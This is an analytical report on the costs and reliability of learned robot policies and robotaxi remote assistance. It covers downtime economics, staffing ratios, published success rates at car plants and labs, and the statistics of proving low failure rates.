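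At the rate Siemens gives for car plants, a minute of downtime costs about $38,000. A robot that saved $0.20 per task and stopped the whole plant for a minute whenever it failed would lose money if it failed more than once in 190,000 tasks. At the consumer-goods rate of $600 a minute, the limit would be one failure in 3,000 tasks. These are extreme cases, since one robot seldom stops a whole plant. Reliamag's *Industrial Downtime Cost Benchmarks* treats the published figures as a starting point, because profit margins, stocks and restart losses differ so much between plants.

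In warehouses, which the Siemens survey does not cover, the cost of a stop depends heavily on the layout. Suppose fifty robots work side by side, each picking one item a minute, and each pick is worth $0.50. If one robot stops for ten minutes, the warehouse loses ten picks, or $5. If the conveyor that serves all fifty jams for ten minutes, the warehouse loses 500 picks, or $250, and orders may miss the evening's lorries.

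### How many robots one person can support

Most failures that don't break anything still take up someone's time. If a robot needs help every 60 minutes and each intervention takes three, twelve robots keep an attendant busy for 36 minutes an hour, or 60% of the time. In general,

robots per attendant = time between requests × share of time busy ÷ time per request

A robot that attempts one task a minute and needs help once an hour has a success rate of 98.3%. If an attendant costs $30 an hour and serves twelve robots, the labor comes to $2.50 per robot per hour, or about four cents per task.

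One attendant could serve at most twenty robots, and only by never being idle. Requests sometimes arrive together, and robots produce nothing while they wait. The table shows the results of a standard queueing model in which requests arrive at random and handling times vary around an average of three minutes.

| Robots per attendant | Share of time attendant is busy | Average wait for the attendant | Share of robots running |
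| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 55% | 2.7 minutes | 91% |
| 18 | 78% | 6.3 minutes | 87% |
| 24 | 93% | 14 minutes | 78% |

With twelve robots, the attendant is busy 55% of the time instead of 60%, because stopped robots make no new requests. Going from 12 to 24 robots adds fewer than eight running robots, because more robots are stopped waiting for the attendant. This can still be worthwhile if robots are cheap and attendants are expensive.

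Robots wait much less for help when they share a pool of attendants. If ten attendants share 120 robots, the average wait falls below five seconds with much the same workload per person, because all ten are rarely busy at once. This is a strong reason to provide help remotely, since a person at a screen can switch between distant robots without walking to them.

But sharing attendants doesn't shorten the wait in a common-cause failure, when one event stops many machines together. Suppose a supplier changes to a shiny wrapper that none of the robots can grip. If twelve robots stop at once, the last one waits 33 minutes for a lone attendant. With 120 stopped robots and ten attendants, the last ones wait just as long, because each attendant still has twelve robots to deal with. An operator who plans staffing from the average number of requests will have far too few people on such a day.

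Some operators have described how they handle delays. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that if a truck's request goes unanswered, the truck should still get to safety, for example by pulling off the freeway. If this works as intended, a long queue delays the freight without endangering anyone. In reply to the same inquiry, the robotaxi company Zoox wrote that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, adds staff, moves work to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. Making fewer robotaxis available keeps the queue short but loses fares.

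### Staffing of robotaxi fleets

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the most detailed staffing figures from a US company. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, which drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week. That is about 43 cars per agent and 34 rides per agent-hour. Even if every agent cost $30 an hour, their help would cost less than a dollar per ride.

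The figure of 43 includes parked cars. If the cars average 20 miles per hour while driving, about 1,200 are moving at any moment, or 17 per agent. That is still far too many for the agents to drive remotely.

The staffing figures are much less informative about how often the cars need advice. In its letter to Markey, Waymo says a typical exchange lasts only seconds. If exchanges averaged 20 seconds and agents were busy 60% of the time, 70 agents could answer one request for every three miles the fleet drives. The true rate may be far lower, and Waymo says the cars resolve most requests themselves before an agent answers. But it treats both the request rate and its operator-to-vehicle ratio as confidential. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies the office asked refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in.

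Chinese companies are more open about the ratio and present it to investors as a sign of progress. Pony.ai said in its *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2025) that it expected to have one remote assistant per 30 vehicles by the end of that year. WeRide (2026) told investors that it had gone from one per 10 vehicles in 2024 to one per 40, and that this makes labour cost "marginal". According to Human Progress (2026), Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but have relaxed the rule.

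Pony.ai also reported net revenue of RMB 299 per vehicle per day for its newest robotaxis in Guangzhou, which makes it possible to estimate how much the ratio matters. Suppose it costs RMB 900 a day to keep one remote assistant's desk staffed around the clock. (This wage figure is an assumption.)

| Vehicles per assistant | Cost per vehicle per day | Share of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | RMB 300 | 100% |
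| 10 | RMB 90 | 30% |
| 30 | RMB 30 | 10% |
| 40 | RMB 22.50 | 7.5% |

Under the old rule, remote assistants alone would have used up all the revenue. Most of the saving comes from the first increases in the number of vehicles per assistant, and going from 30 to 40 saves only RMB 7.50 per vehicle per day. WeRide's description of the cost as marginal is therefore plausible, but only for remote assistance.

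A robotaxi service also needs people to clean and repair cars and to fetch the ones that get stuck. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston, who modelled these costs using company documents, observations of commercial services and interviews with 27 experts. They found that labour remained a significant expense, and that replacing taxis with robotaxis would cut frontline jobs by 57% to 76%. If one remote assistant replaced every 40 drivers and no other staff were needed, the cut would be over 97%. The study predates the latest ratios of remote assistants to cars, but a service with better ratios would still need cleaners and mechanics.

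A fleet can also cover its operating costs while its owner loses money. Caixin's *Pony AI Achieves Per-Vehicle Profit Milestone in Two Cities* (2026) reports a profit per vehicle but continuing losses for the company. WeRide's *Unaudited Financial Results for the Second Quarter and First Half* (2026) show a quarterly loss of RMB 400.7 million, with RMB 434.3 million spent on research and development. That research spending comes to about RMB 1,400 per day for each of WeRide's 3,400 driverless vehicles, although some of it went on driver-assistance systems for ordinary cars. No staffing ratio can offset a cost that large, so WeRide needs a much larger fleet to spread it over, or other products to pay for it.

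Public staffing figures for remotely assisted factory and warehouse robots are harder to find.

### Which jobs robots take first

If two jobs offer the same saving per task, the break-even formula shows that it is better to automate the one with cheaper failures. A parcel that slips back into its bin only has to be picked up again, while dropping a windscreen onto a half-built car means paying for the windscreen, a repair and perhaps a stopped line. A robot that succeeds 98% of the time can therefore pay for itself much sooner picking parcels than fitting windscreens.

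The preference for work where failures are cheap matters mainly for learned robots, which fail more often than ordinary industrial arms. Those arms can weld car bodies in plants where stops are extremely expensive because their fixed routines rarely fail.

The humanoid trial at a BMW plant fits the pattern only partly. The robots loaded metal parts for an ordinary robot to weld, so a person could correct a badly placed part before it became part of a car. However, Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* gives targets of over 99% correct placements and zero interventions per shift. With an 84-second cycle and a ten-hour shift, 99% would allow about four bad loads, and a robot that met the placement target could still miss the intervention target if a person had to fix them. Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025)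 reports that Figure did not disclose how well the robots did against these targets, so outsiders cannot tell whether they would have paid for themselves.

Robotaxis are a harder case, because their worst failures kill people. Even so, there were about 8,000 commercial robotaxis worldwide at the end of 2025, according to an International Energy Agency estimate cited by Salvador. One reason is the potential saving, since the driver can account for more than half the cost of a conventional taxi. Another is that the most common failures probably cost little, such as when a car stops at an unusual obstacle and a remote assistant gets it moving again in seconds.

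Sending someone out to a car is much more expensive. Pony.ai's revenue in Guangzhou works out at RMB 13 per ride, so a call-out that cost RMB 260 would use up the revenue from twenty rides. Safety sets separate and much stricter limits on crashes, whatever the saving per ride.

Companies also deploy machines before they are cheaper than people, as they have with robotaxis. The International Energy Agency found that robotaxi rides still cost more than ordinary ride-hailing in the US and China, though the gap has narrowed. Investors are funding these fleets because they expect savings later, so the fleets are weak evidence of where automation is already profitable.

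### When 95% is enough

A robot that succeeds 95% of the time can be profitable where failures are cheap to fix, though that rate would be far too low at most stations on a car assembly line. If the robot saves $0.20 per task, it breaks even when each failure costs $4. Suppose a remote worker can fix a failed pick in 30 seconds by marking on a camera image where the robot should grip. If the worker costs $30 an hour and is busy 60% of the time, each fix costs about $0.42, which adds about $0.02 to the average cost of a task. The owner keeps most of the saving, and one worker can serve 24 robots.

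Retries improve the economics further. If the robot notices its failures and a second attempt fixes four out of five, only 1% of tasks need a person. One worker can then serve about 120 robots, even though each still fails on 5% of first attempts. Insisting on 99.9% reliability before installing these robots would mean giving up money for no benefit.

The advantage shrinks quickly if help is slow. If each fix takes three minutes because someone has to walk over to the robot, and there are no retries, one worker can serve only four robots. Help then costs 12.5 cents per task, more than half the saving, not counting production lost while the robot waits.

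Unnoticed failures are a bigger problem. Suppose one failure in twenty sends a customer the wrong item, and correcting the mistake costs $20. At a 95% success rate, this adds five cents per task, and the robot with 30-second remote fixes stays comfortably profitable. If the item is a medicine and the mistake costs $200, it adds 50 cents per task, and the robot loses money however cheap its other failures are.

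## How often learned robot policies succeed, and why they fail

Learned robot policies succeed at some tasks nearly every time and at others less than half the time, even with the same robot and software. In a 2026 trial at two car plants, a humanoid succeeded in 96% of its attempts. If a robot saves $0.20 per task, that success rate is high enough when a failure costs less than $5, but far too low when a failure stops a production line. Most published success rates come from the companies that make the robots or their software, and many are published without the number of attempts or the amount of human help.

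### Gemini Robotics 2 and 2.5

In July 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, a vision-language-action model that can control a whole humanoid or a pair of arms on a bench. In one demonstration, Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2 walks to a table, picks up a watering can and puts it in a bin on a low shelf (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Google DeepMind also published success rates for eleven kinds of task, which Utomo (2026) reproduces in *Gemini Robotics 2*.

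| Robot | Task | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo 2 with Inspire hands | Pick up an object from a shelf | 76.3% |
| | Pick up an object from a table | 68.4% |
| | Pick up an object from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo 2 with SharpaWave hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| | Tie a rubbish bag | 44% |
| | Seal a ziplock bag | 40% |
| | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Use a dustpan | 32% |
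| Franka Duo, two arms with grippers | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
| | Sort tools into kits | 78.9% |
| | General pick and place | 74.2% |

One trained model produced all eleven results. With the same five-fingered hand, the robot nearly always unscrewed a bulb but usually failed to screw one in. Utomo attributes the gap to alignment, because the robot has to keep the thread straight while screwing a bulb in. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* takes the table as a sign that grippers are becoming reliable while humanlike hands remain fragile. That may be right, but the grippers did different tasks on a different robot, so the hands' tasks may simply have been harder.

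In the text of her announcement, Parada does not give the number of attempts or say whether people could help. The five success rates for the SharpaWave hand are all multiples of 4%, which suggests 25 attempts at each task. If so, the hand screwed in a bulb nine times, for a rate of 36%, and one more success would have raised the rate to 40%.

In November, Google DeepMind followed with Gemini Robotics 2.5, which it tested on more than 200 tasks. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, lists some of the results next to those of an earlier model.

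| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serve pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Take down a hanging mug | 29% | 75% |
| Untie a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hang up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Fold trousers | 0% | 40% |

Google DeepMind reports that, overall, success rates improved by 30% to 100%, depending on the type of task, and that the work was done 20% to 30% faster. These are relative gains, so a 100% improvement could be a rise from 20% to 40%. They must be averages over many tasks, since success with the tongs rose twentyfold. The table shows only seven of these tasks, and a company has a reason to show the ones that improved most.

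The July and November results are hard to compare. Gemini Robotics 2 succeeded at a dustpan task 32% of the time in July, but the earlier model in the November comparison never swept anything into a dustpan. Either the November task was harder or the earlier model was not Gemini Robotics 2. A buyer therefore cannot use the rise from 0% to 52% to judge how much sweeping improved between July and November.

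### Sorting car parts at Mercedes-Benz

The 96% success rate comes from a proof of concept with Gemini Robotics 2.5 at Mercedes-Benz plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. According to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), Apollo 2 picked up loose metal brackets and placed them in designated containers. A second model, Gemini Robotics ER, kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

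A second report from 凤凰网, *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), adds that the robot worked autonomously on active production lines. It notes that Google DeepMind did not disclose how long the task lasted, how many attempts the robot made or how fast the line ran.

Neither outlet says whether an attempt means one bracket or a whole tray. If a tray holds ten brackets and errors are independent, a robot that places 96% of brackets correctly fills only 66% of trays without an error. To fill 96% of trays without an error, it would have to place about 99.6% of brackets correctly.

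The news accounts also do not distinguish minor errors, such as a bracket that lands beside its tray, from more serious ones, such as a wrong bracket that reaches the production line.

Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of additional training had greatly improved the robot's performance, and that it lost little performance in the move to the real line. This is encouraging because learned policies often do worse in new surroundings. However, Cardenas's company makes the robot, and the news accounts give no figure for the loss.

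### Figure's robots at BMW

Figure's humanoid robots ran for more than 1,250 hours at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, during 2025 and loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding. At ten hours per shift, that is 125 shifts, or about six months of working days.

In each cycle, a robot had to place three parts to within 5 millimetres. BMW's process allowed 84 seconds per cycle, including 37 seconds for loading. Figure counted a cycle as a success only if all three parts were in the right place, so a 99% success rate requires the robot to place each part correctly about 99.7% of the time.

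The 99% and the zero interventions per shift were goals that Figure had set in advance, not results, as heise online's *Humanoid robot Figure 02 helps build over 30,000 BMW X3s* also reports.

*Figure 03 at BMW* (Nestler, 2026) reports a 99% success rate as an achieved result and credits it to Figure 03. But BMW Group says Figure 02 did the work and describes Figure 03 as its successor, meant for a different job in logistics. Figure's account mentions "every intervention logged", which suggests that people sometimes had to step in.

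The published totals allow a rough check on the pace. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts take 30,000 cycles, which matches the 30,000 cars that Figure says the robots helped build. Nonstop work at 84 seconds per cycle would have produced about 53,600 cycles in 1,250 hours, so the robots completed roughly 56% of the cycles possible at the required pace. The robots may have been slow, or the line may have stopped or made them wait, and Figure does not separate these causes.

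### Longer runs and a controlled comparison

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company in San Francisco, reported in a 2025 paper that robots using its π\*0.6 model made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight. The robots also folded unfamiliar laundry for more than two hours without interruption in a home that was new to them, and assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging.

A run of this length is good evidence that a robot can recover from its mistakes, or at least keep working after them. It is weaker evidence about the success rate, because a robot can spoil a drink, make another and keep running. Video demonstrations have the same weakness. Utomo notes that in 2026 Figure released a four-minute video of a robot working at a dishwasher but gave no success rate for any task.

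The most careful trial of learned policies comes from the Toyota Research Institute. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) compared models trained on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, including the institute's own recordings of more than 500 tasks, with policies that had each learned a single task. The comparison took 1,800 attempts on real robots, 50 for each combination of task, policy and conditions. The tests were blind and in random order, so that nobody could favour a policy by setting out its objects more carefully. The tasks ranged from moving fruit to coring an apple and installing a bicycle brake rotor.

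The models trained first on many tasks and then on the task in question did better overall than the single-task policies. The researchers deliberately made the tasks difficult, aiming for success rates near 50%, where differences between policies are easiest to see. The absolute success rates therefore don't measure how reliable robots are in general.

They also found that a time limit could change the success rate. Robots turned a mug the right way up more often in the laboratory than in simulation, although simulation has less uncertainty. In the laboratory, the operator decided when to end an attempt, while the simulator ended every attempt after a fixed time. When the researchers applied the simulator's limit to the laboratory attempts, the success rate fell to a similarly low level.

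### Why policies fail

The cause of a particular failure is often hard to find. Gao and colleagues give the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The failure looks much the same afterwards whether the robot's estimate of the cup's position was out of date, the grip was unsuitable, or the arm moved too late.

Replacing one part of a robot system can help identify the cause of its failures. Google DeepMind tested its planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, by having it direct a learned policy on a real robot, and then a person operating a robot remotely. In the figures that Utomo reproduces, the planner scored 60% with the policy and 74% with the person. If the tasks were the same, replacing the policy with a person eliminated about a third of the failures. Most of the remaining failures must have come from the planner's instructions or from tasks that are hard even for a person.

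**Rare situations and distribution shift.** A policy learns from examples, and rare situations provide few. If one parcel in 1,000 is leaking, a set of 200 demonstrations probably includes no leaking parcel, but a robot that handles one parcel a minute will encounter one about every 17 hours. The Toyota researchers saw the effect of scarce data in two simulated tasks, putting a banana on a saucer and putting a kiwi in the centre of a table. The policies did much worse on these than on most of the similar tasks, partly because the researchers had only 49 demonstrations of each.

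Distribution shift can make even common situations unfamiliar to a robot. When the Toyota researchers deliberately changed the test conditions, success fell on most tasks. Broad training helped more under the changed conditions, where models that had it clearly outperformed single-task policies in 10 of 16 simulated tasks, compared with 3 of 16 under normal conditions. These models still succeeded less often than they had under normal conditions, so a robot will probably do worse in a new building than in the developer's laboratory, at least at first.

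A robot's small errors can also build up by putting it in unfamiliar situations. If a gripper drifts a centimetre to one side, the camera's view no longer matches any demonstration, because the people who gave the demonstrations did not drift. The next movement is then more likely to be wrong, and the robot drifts further.

Suppose a policy makes ten decisions a second, has a one in 10,000 chance of leaving the familiar path at each decision, and never finds its way back. In a one-minute task, it has about a 6% chance of getting lost and makes 18 bad decisions on average. In a ten-minute task, the chance rises to 45% and the average to about 1,500 bad decisions. The task is ten times as long but has more than 80 times as many bad decisions. While the chance of getting lost is small, their number grows with the square of the task's length:

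expected bad decisions ≈ ε × T² ÷ 2

Here ε is the chance of an error at each decision and T is the number of decisions. The growth is much slower if the policy can recover from its errors.

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) trained a program to drive in a racing video game by imitating a person. The program kept falling off the track, and more laps of good driving did not help because they contained hardly any examples of getting back on course.

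Some failures begin when a model misreads the scene. According to figures in Utomo, Gemini Robotics ER 2 is right 82.4% of the time when it judges from video whether a robot has completed its task, and 57.4% of the time when it places an image in one of five stages of progress. Both scores were the highest among the models Google DeepMind compared.

Such errors matter because a robot will not retry a failed task that has been marked as complete. If the model is equally accurate on successes and failures, and it classified 1,000 tasks of which 960 succeeded, it would miss 7 of the 40 failures and wrongly label 169 successes as failures. Repeating those 169 tasks might undo work the robot had done correctly.

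Gao and colleagues point out that a camera image shows an object's shape but can leave its weight, its friction and the state of contact uncertain. The robot's own hand may also block the view just as it touches something. In one of the Toyota group's simulated tasks, the robot had to push a coaster to a mug. All the demonstrations pushed the coaster from the side, which works only if the gripper is at the right height, and the success rate was low.

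Soft objects are harder still because they change shape as the robot handles them. Gemini Robotics 2.5 closed a rigid toolbox lid in 93% of attempts but folded trousers in 40%. Folding also takes more steps, so the softness of the cloth probably explains only part of the difference.

**Hardware wear.** A robot's hardware can fail even when its policy is right. At BMW, the forearm of Figure's robot failed more often than any other part. It fit three joints' worth of movement into a tight space that was hard to cool, and it contained a circuit board that passed signals to the wrist motors. Figure removed the board and the moving cables from its next robot. The company describes hardware failures as minimal but doesn't say how many there were, so outsiders can't calculate the mean time between failures (MTBF) from the 1,250 hours of operation.

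Wear can also cause failures before anything breaks. As a joint loosens, the same command produces a slightly different movement, so the policy is controlling a robot that differs from the one it was trained on.

**Confident output when wrong.** A policy that has learned to copy demonstrations outputs a movement whatever the camera shows, and it cannot signal that it is unsure unless its developers add a way to do so. In a simulated task that involved turning a cup upside down, one of the Toyota models succeeded in 67 of 200 attempts. In 89 of the 133 failures, the robot never left its starting position, but the policy kept issuing commands without reporting a problem. The freezing happened under normal conditions and disappeared when the researchers changed them, so unusual surroundings cannot explain it.

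Agia distinguishes erratic behaviour, in which a policy's successive plans conflict, from behaviour that is consistent but makes no progress on the task. A monitor can detect erratic behaviour by comparing the plans. Consistent failures, such as moving steadily towards the wrong place, are harder to detect because the monitor has to check the robot's behaviour against what it should be doing.

### Being right once and being right every time

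A success rate combines random errors with errors that recur whenever the same situation does. Suppose two robots each place 96% of brackets correctly. The first drops 4% of brackets at random. The second always fails on one type of bracket, which makes up 4% of the total. If both detect their failures and retry once, the first robot's success rate rises to 99.84%, while the second's stays at 96%. However, the second robot's owner can avoid all of its failures by giving the difficult type to a person.

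One correct placement is weak evidence that a robot can handle a part every time. On a production line, the robot handles the same kind of part thousands of times, at slightly different angles and in slightly different light, and every failure costs the owner money.

### Why the average can rise while the worst cases stay

Training usually reduces the average error over all examples, so a situation that appears in one example in 1,000 has little influence on the learned policy, even if it is the one in which the robot could hurt someone.

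Suppose 95% of a robot's tasks are ordinary and 5% are hard, perhaps because the parts are tangled. At first the robot succeeds at 90% of the ordinary tasks and 20% of the hard ones, for an average of 86.5%. More training raises its success rate on ordinary tasks to 99% but leaves the rate on hard tasks at 20%. The average rises to 95%, and hard tasks now account for four-fifths of the failures, up from less than a third. Even a perfect record on the ordinary tasks would bring the average only to 96%.

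Performance on some tasks can get worse even as the average improves. The Toyota group's broadly trained models beat the single-task policies overall, but the one that froze in the cup task did much worse there than the single-task policy. A factory that chose that model for its average and used it to turn cups would have got worse results.

### Learning from corrections and practice

To keep the racing car from falling off the track, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell let the program drive, recorded the situations its mistakes led to, and added them to the training examples with the steering an expert would have chosen. After 15 rounds, the car no longer fell off. Many robot developers now use a similar method, in which an operator takes over when the robot goes wrong and shows it how to recover.

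A robot can also improve through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which it repeats the actions that led to success. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined this with human corrections on real robots. The robots succeeded nearly every time on precise tasks after one to two and a half hours of training per task. On average, they succeeded twice as often as robots that had only copied demonstrations, and worked 1.8 times as fast. Each task had its own policy and was performed in a laboratory, so the result shows what practice can do in a narrow setting.

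Physical Intelligence applied a related method to its much larger general model. The robots practised, and people corrected some of their mistakes. A second model estimated how close the robots were to success at each moment, so that the policy could learn which actions had helped. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the work the robots completed in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate.

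Halving the failure rate is a large improvement for one round of training, but high reliability takes many halvings. A robot that fails at 5% of its tasks would need about nine halvings to reach one failure in 10,000. Each round also needs more practice than the last, because failures become rarer. At a 99.9% success rate and one task a minute, a single robot would have to work continuously for 69 days to produce 100 failures to learn from. A hundred robots could do it in about 17 hours, which gives companies with large fleets an advantage. Even then, the most common kinds of failure would make up most of the 100.

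Simulation lets robots practise rare situations without waiting for them to occur. 凤凰网 reports that Google DeepMind used its general model Gemini 4 Argon to build virtual copies of real scenes and generate thousands of practice attempts. The model also analysed videos of failures, suggested causes and tested fixes in simulation and on real robots. How useful this practice is depends on how closely the simulation matches the real world. In the Toyota study, every policy was more successful at placing the kiwi with a real robot than in simulation, and the researchers did not yet know why.

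## How much testing it takes to prove a low failure rate

When a robot fails only once in 10,000 tasks, its developer has few failures to learn from and its buyer has few to count. Ten successes in a row are weak evidence of such a low failure rate, because a robot that fails once in 50 tasks would also complete ten in a row 82% of the time. A convincing test has to be long enough that a worse robot would probably fail at least once.

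### The zero-failure formula

Suppose a robot succeeds in each trial with probability R, independently of the other trials. The chance of n successes in a row is Rⁿ. A developer who wants to show 99% reliability can choose n so that a robot at exactly 99% would have only a 5% chance of a flawless run. If the robot then has one, the developer can claim at least 99% reliability with 95% confidence. In general, for a confidence C,

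Rⁿ = 1 − C, so n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R)

| Reliability per trial | Flawless trials for 95% confidence | Flawless trials for 99% confidence | Time for 95% at one trial a minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 299 | 459 | 5 hours |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 50 hours |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 46,050 | 500 hours |

At 95% confidence, the amount of testing required is about three divided by the target failure rate, so a target ten times stricter requires ten times as much testing.

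A confidence of 95% means that a robot whose reliability is at or below the target would pass the test at most one time in 20. It does not mean that a robot that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough. If a developer tested only bad robots, one would occasionally pass, and every robot that passed would still be bad.

The test also fails many robots that meet the requirement. A robot that is 99.5% reliable has half the allowed failure rate, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. To have a 95% chance of passing, a robot would need to fail less than once in about 5,800 trials, a failure rate nearly 60 times lower than the 1% allowed.

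### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock applied the formula to driving by treating each mile as a trial. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no deadlier than human drivers. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

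A fleet that has a death can still pass a longer test. If m is the number of deaths to expect at the human rate, the chance of seeing k or fewer is

e⁻ᵐ × (1 + m + m²/2 + … + mᵏ/k!)

This chance falls to 5% when m is 3.00 for no deaths, 4.74 for one and 6.30 for two. Dividing each value of m by the human rate gives the mileages in the table. The last two columns show how often a car that is safer than human drivers would pass.

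| Deaths allowed | Miles needed | Chance of passing if twice as safe | Chance of passing if five times as safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 275 million | 22% | 55% |
| 1 | 435 million | 31% | 75% |
| 2 | 578 million | 39% | 87% |
| 10 | 1.56 billion | 77% | over 99% |

The developer has to choose a row of the table before the test begins, because extending the test after a death raises the chance of passing. Suppose a fleet has the same fatality rate as human drivers, and its developer starts with the 275-million-mile test, extends it to 435 million miles after one death, and extends it to 578 million after a second. The fleet's chance of passing at one of the three points is about 9%, compared with 5% if the developer had fixed the length in advance.

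Measuring the death rate takes far more driving than showing that it is below a limit. The number of deaths in a test varies by roughly its square root, so estimating the rate to within 20% at 95% confidence requires (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculate that this would take 8.8 billion miles at the human death rate, or 400 years of driving by their test fleet. A car five times as safe would need 44 billion miles to reach 96 deaths.

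Small improvements take the most testing to prove. If a car's death rate is 20% below the human rate, a test needs 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that the car is safer at all. If the rate is 5% below, the test needs 215 billion miles. A regulator could set an easier standard, such as proof that the car is at most 20% worse than human drivers. By the same formula, a car that is actually 20% safer would then need about 2.8 billion miles.

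Commercial fleets are now much larger than the one Kalra and Paddock imagined. In early 2026, Waymo reported driving four million miles a week. At that pace, a fleet would cover 275 million miles in 16 months, though 8.8 billion miles would still take 42 years. But those miles come from a service already open to the public, so they can't be used to show that it was safe enough to open.

The human rate can also change during a long test. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

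### Rates too low to test

Proving a rate of one failure per billion hours, the aviation target, requires about three billion hours of operation without a failure. One machine would have to run for 342,000 years, or a thousand machines for 342 years.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA analyzed this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also examined whether developers could avoid such long tests by fixing each fault they find and extrapolating from the growing intervals between failures. The statistical models for this still required far too much testing to establish such low failure rates.

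Another idea was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions check each other. If two versions fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. Testing each version enough to show that it fails only once in 100,000 hours takes 300,000 hours, which is feasible. But the combined rate depends on the failures being independent, and Butler and Finelli showed that no feasible experiment could confirm independence at such low rates. Programmers who work separately can still make the same mistake, especially where the problem is difficult.

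Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They asked how much confidence a failure-free test should give someone who starts out knowing nothing about the failure rate. If that person treats all rates as equally likely, then after t hours without a failure, the chance of another s hours without one is

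t ÷ (t + s)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of a million is about 0.1%. Anyone who is confident of a million failure-free hours after a 1,000-hour test must have been almost as confident before it.

Both papers conclude that testing before release cannot show that software is this reliable, but neither implies that software cannot be. A million cars running an hour a day each would accumulate three billion hours in about eight years, but people would be relying on the software all that time.

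### What a few robot trials can show

Robot developers usually have much less ambitious targets, but they also run very few trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 learned methods for controlling robot hands. Researchers had tested 89 of them on real robots but did not report the number of trials for 19 of those. Among the papers that gave a number per task or condition, the most common was ten. Five successes in ten trials are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 24% to 76%.

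Even a perfect score leaves a lot of doubt when the test is short. After 20 successes in 20 trials, Gao and colleagues put the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval at 83.2%. A robot at that limit would fail about 80 times in a 480-task shift. (The zero-failure formula gives a limit of 86%, because it puts the whole 5% risk of error at the lower end, while the interval splits it between the two ends.)

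Comparing two policies takes even more trials, because both success rates are uncertain. Gao and colleagues calculate that an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60% and 70% requires about 356 trials per policy. By the same method, detecting the difference between 99% and 99.9% takes about 1,060 trials per policy, and between 99.9% and 99.99% about 10,700. A factory might value the last two improvements highly, but a laboratory that runs 50 trials of each policy has almost no chance of detecting them.

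Comparing two policies takes fewer trials if both are tested from the same starting arrangements of objects. A hard arrangement then affects both policies, and only the pairs in which one succeeds and the other fails help show which is better. Abuelsamen estimates that 57 matched pairs are enough to detect a 20-point difference in success rate if the outcomes differ in 30% of pairs. Without matching, distinguishing a 40% success rate from a 60% one takes about 97 trials per policy.

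All these counts assume independent trials drawn from the conditions the robot will meet in use. Suppose a warehouse handles 100 kinds of parcel in equal numbers, and the robot always fails on five kinds and succeeds on the rest, so its true reliability is 95%. If a developer picks ten kinds at random and runs 30 trials on each, there is a 58% chance that all 300 trials succeed. The formula would then support a claim of 99% reliability. For claims about unfamiliar objects, the number of different objects matters more than the number of attempts. Abuelsamen calculates that an estimate accurate to ten percentage points requires 93 objects.

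Scoring errors become a problem at high reliability. The TRI LBM Team had a second group of people check about 27% of nearly 2,700 real-robot attempts, and the two groups disagreed about success in 2.3% of the attempts checked. Scoring errors at that rate hardly matter when a policy succeeds half the time, but at 99.9% reliability they would outnumber real failures by more than 20 to one. Someone would then have to check every apparent failure and a large sample of the apparent successes.

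Automation can make it practical to run this many trials, but automatic scoring is not always accurate enough. AutoEval, described by Gao and colleagues, resets the scene and scores each attempt without a person. One of its robot cells completed about 850 attempts at opening and closing drawers in a day, and people had to intervene three times. At that pace, 3,000 trials take three and a half days and 30,000 take five weeks. The developers began using its automatic scorers once they were more than 95% accurate, which is much too low to verify a reliability of 99.99%.

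### Stopping a comparison early

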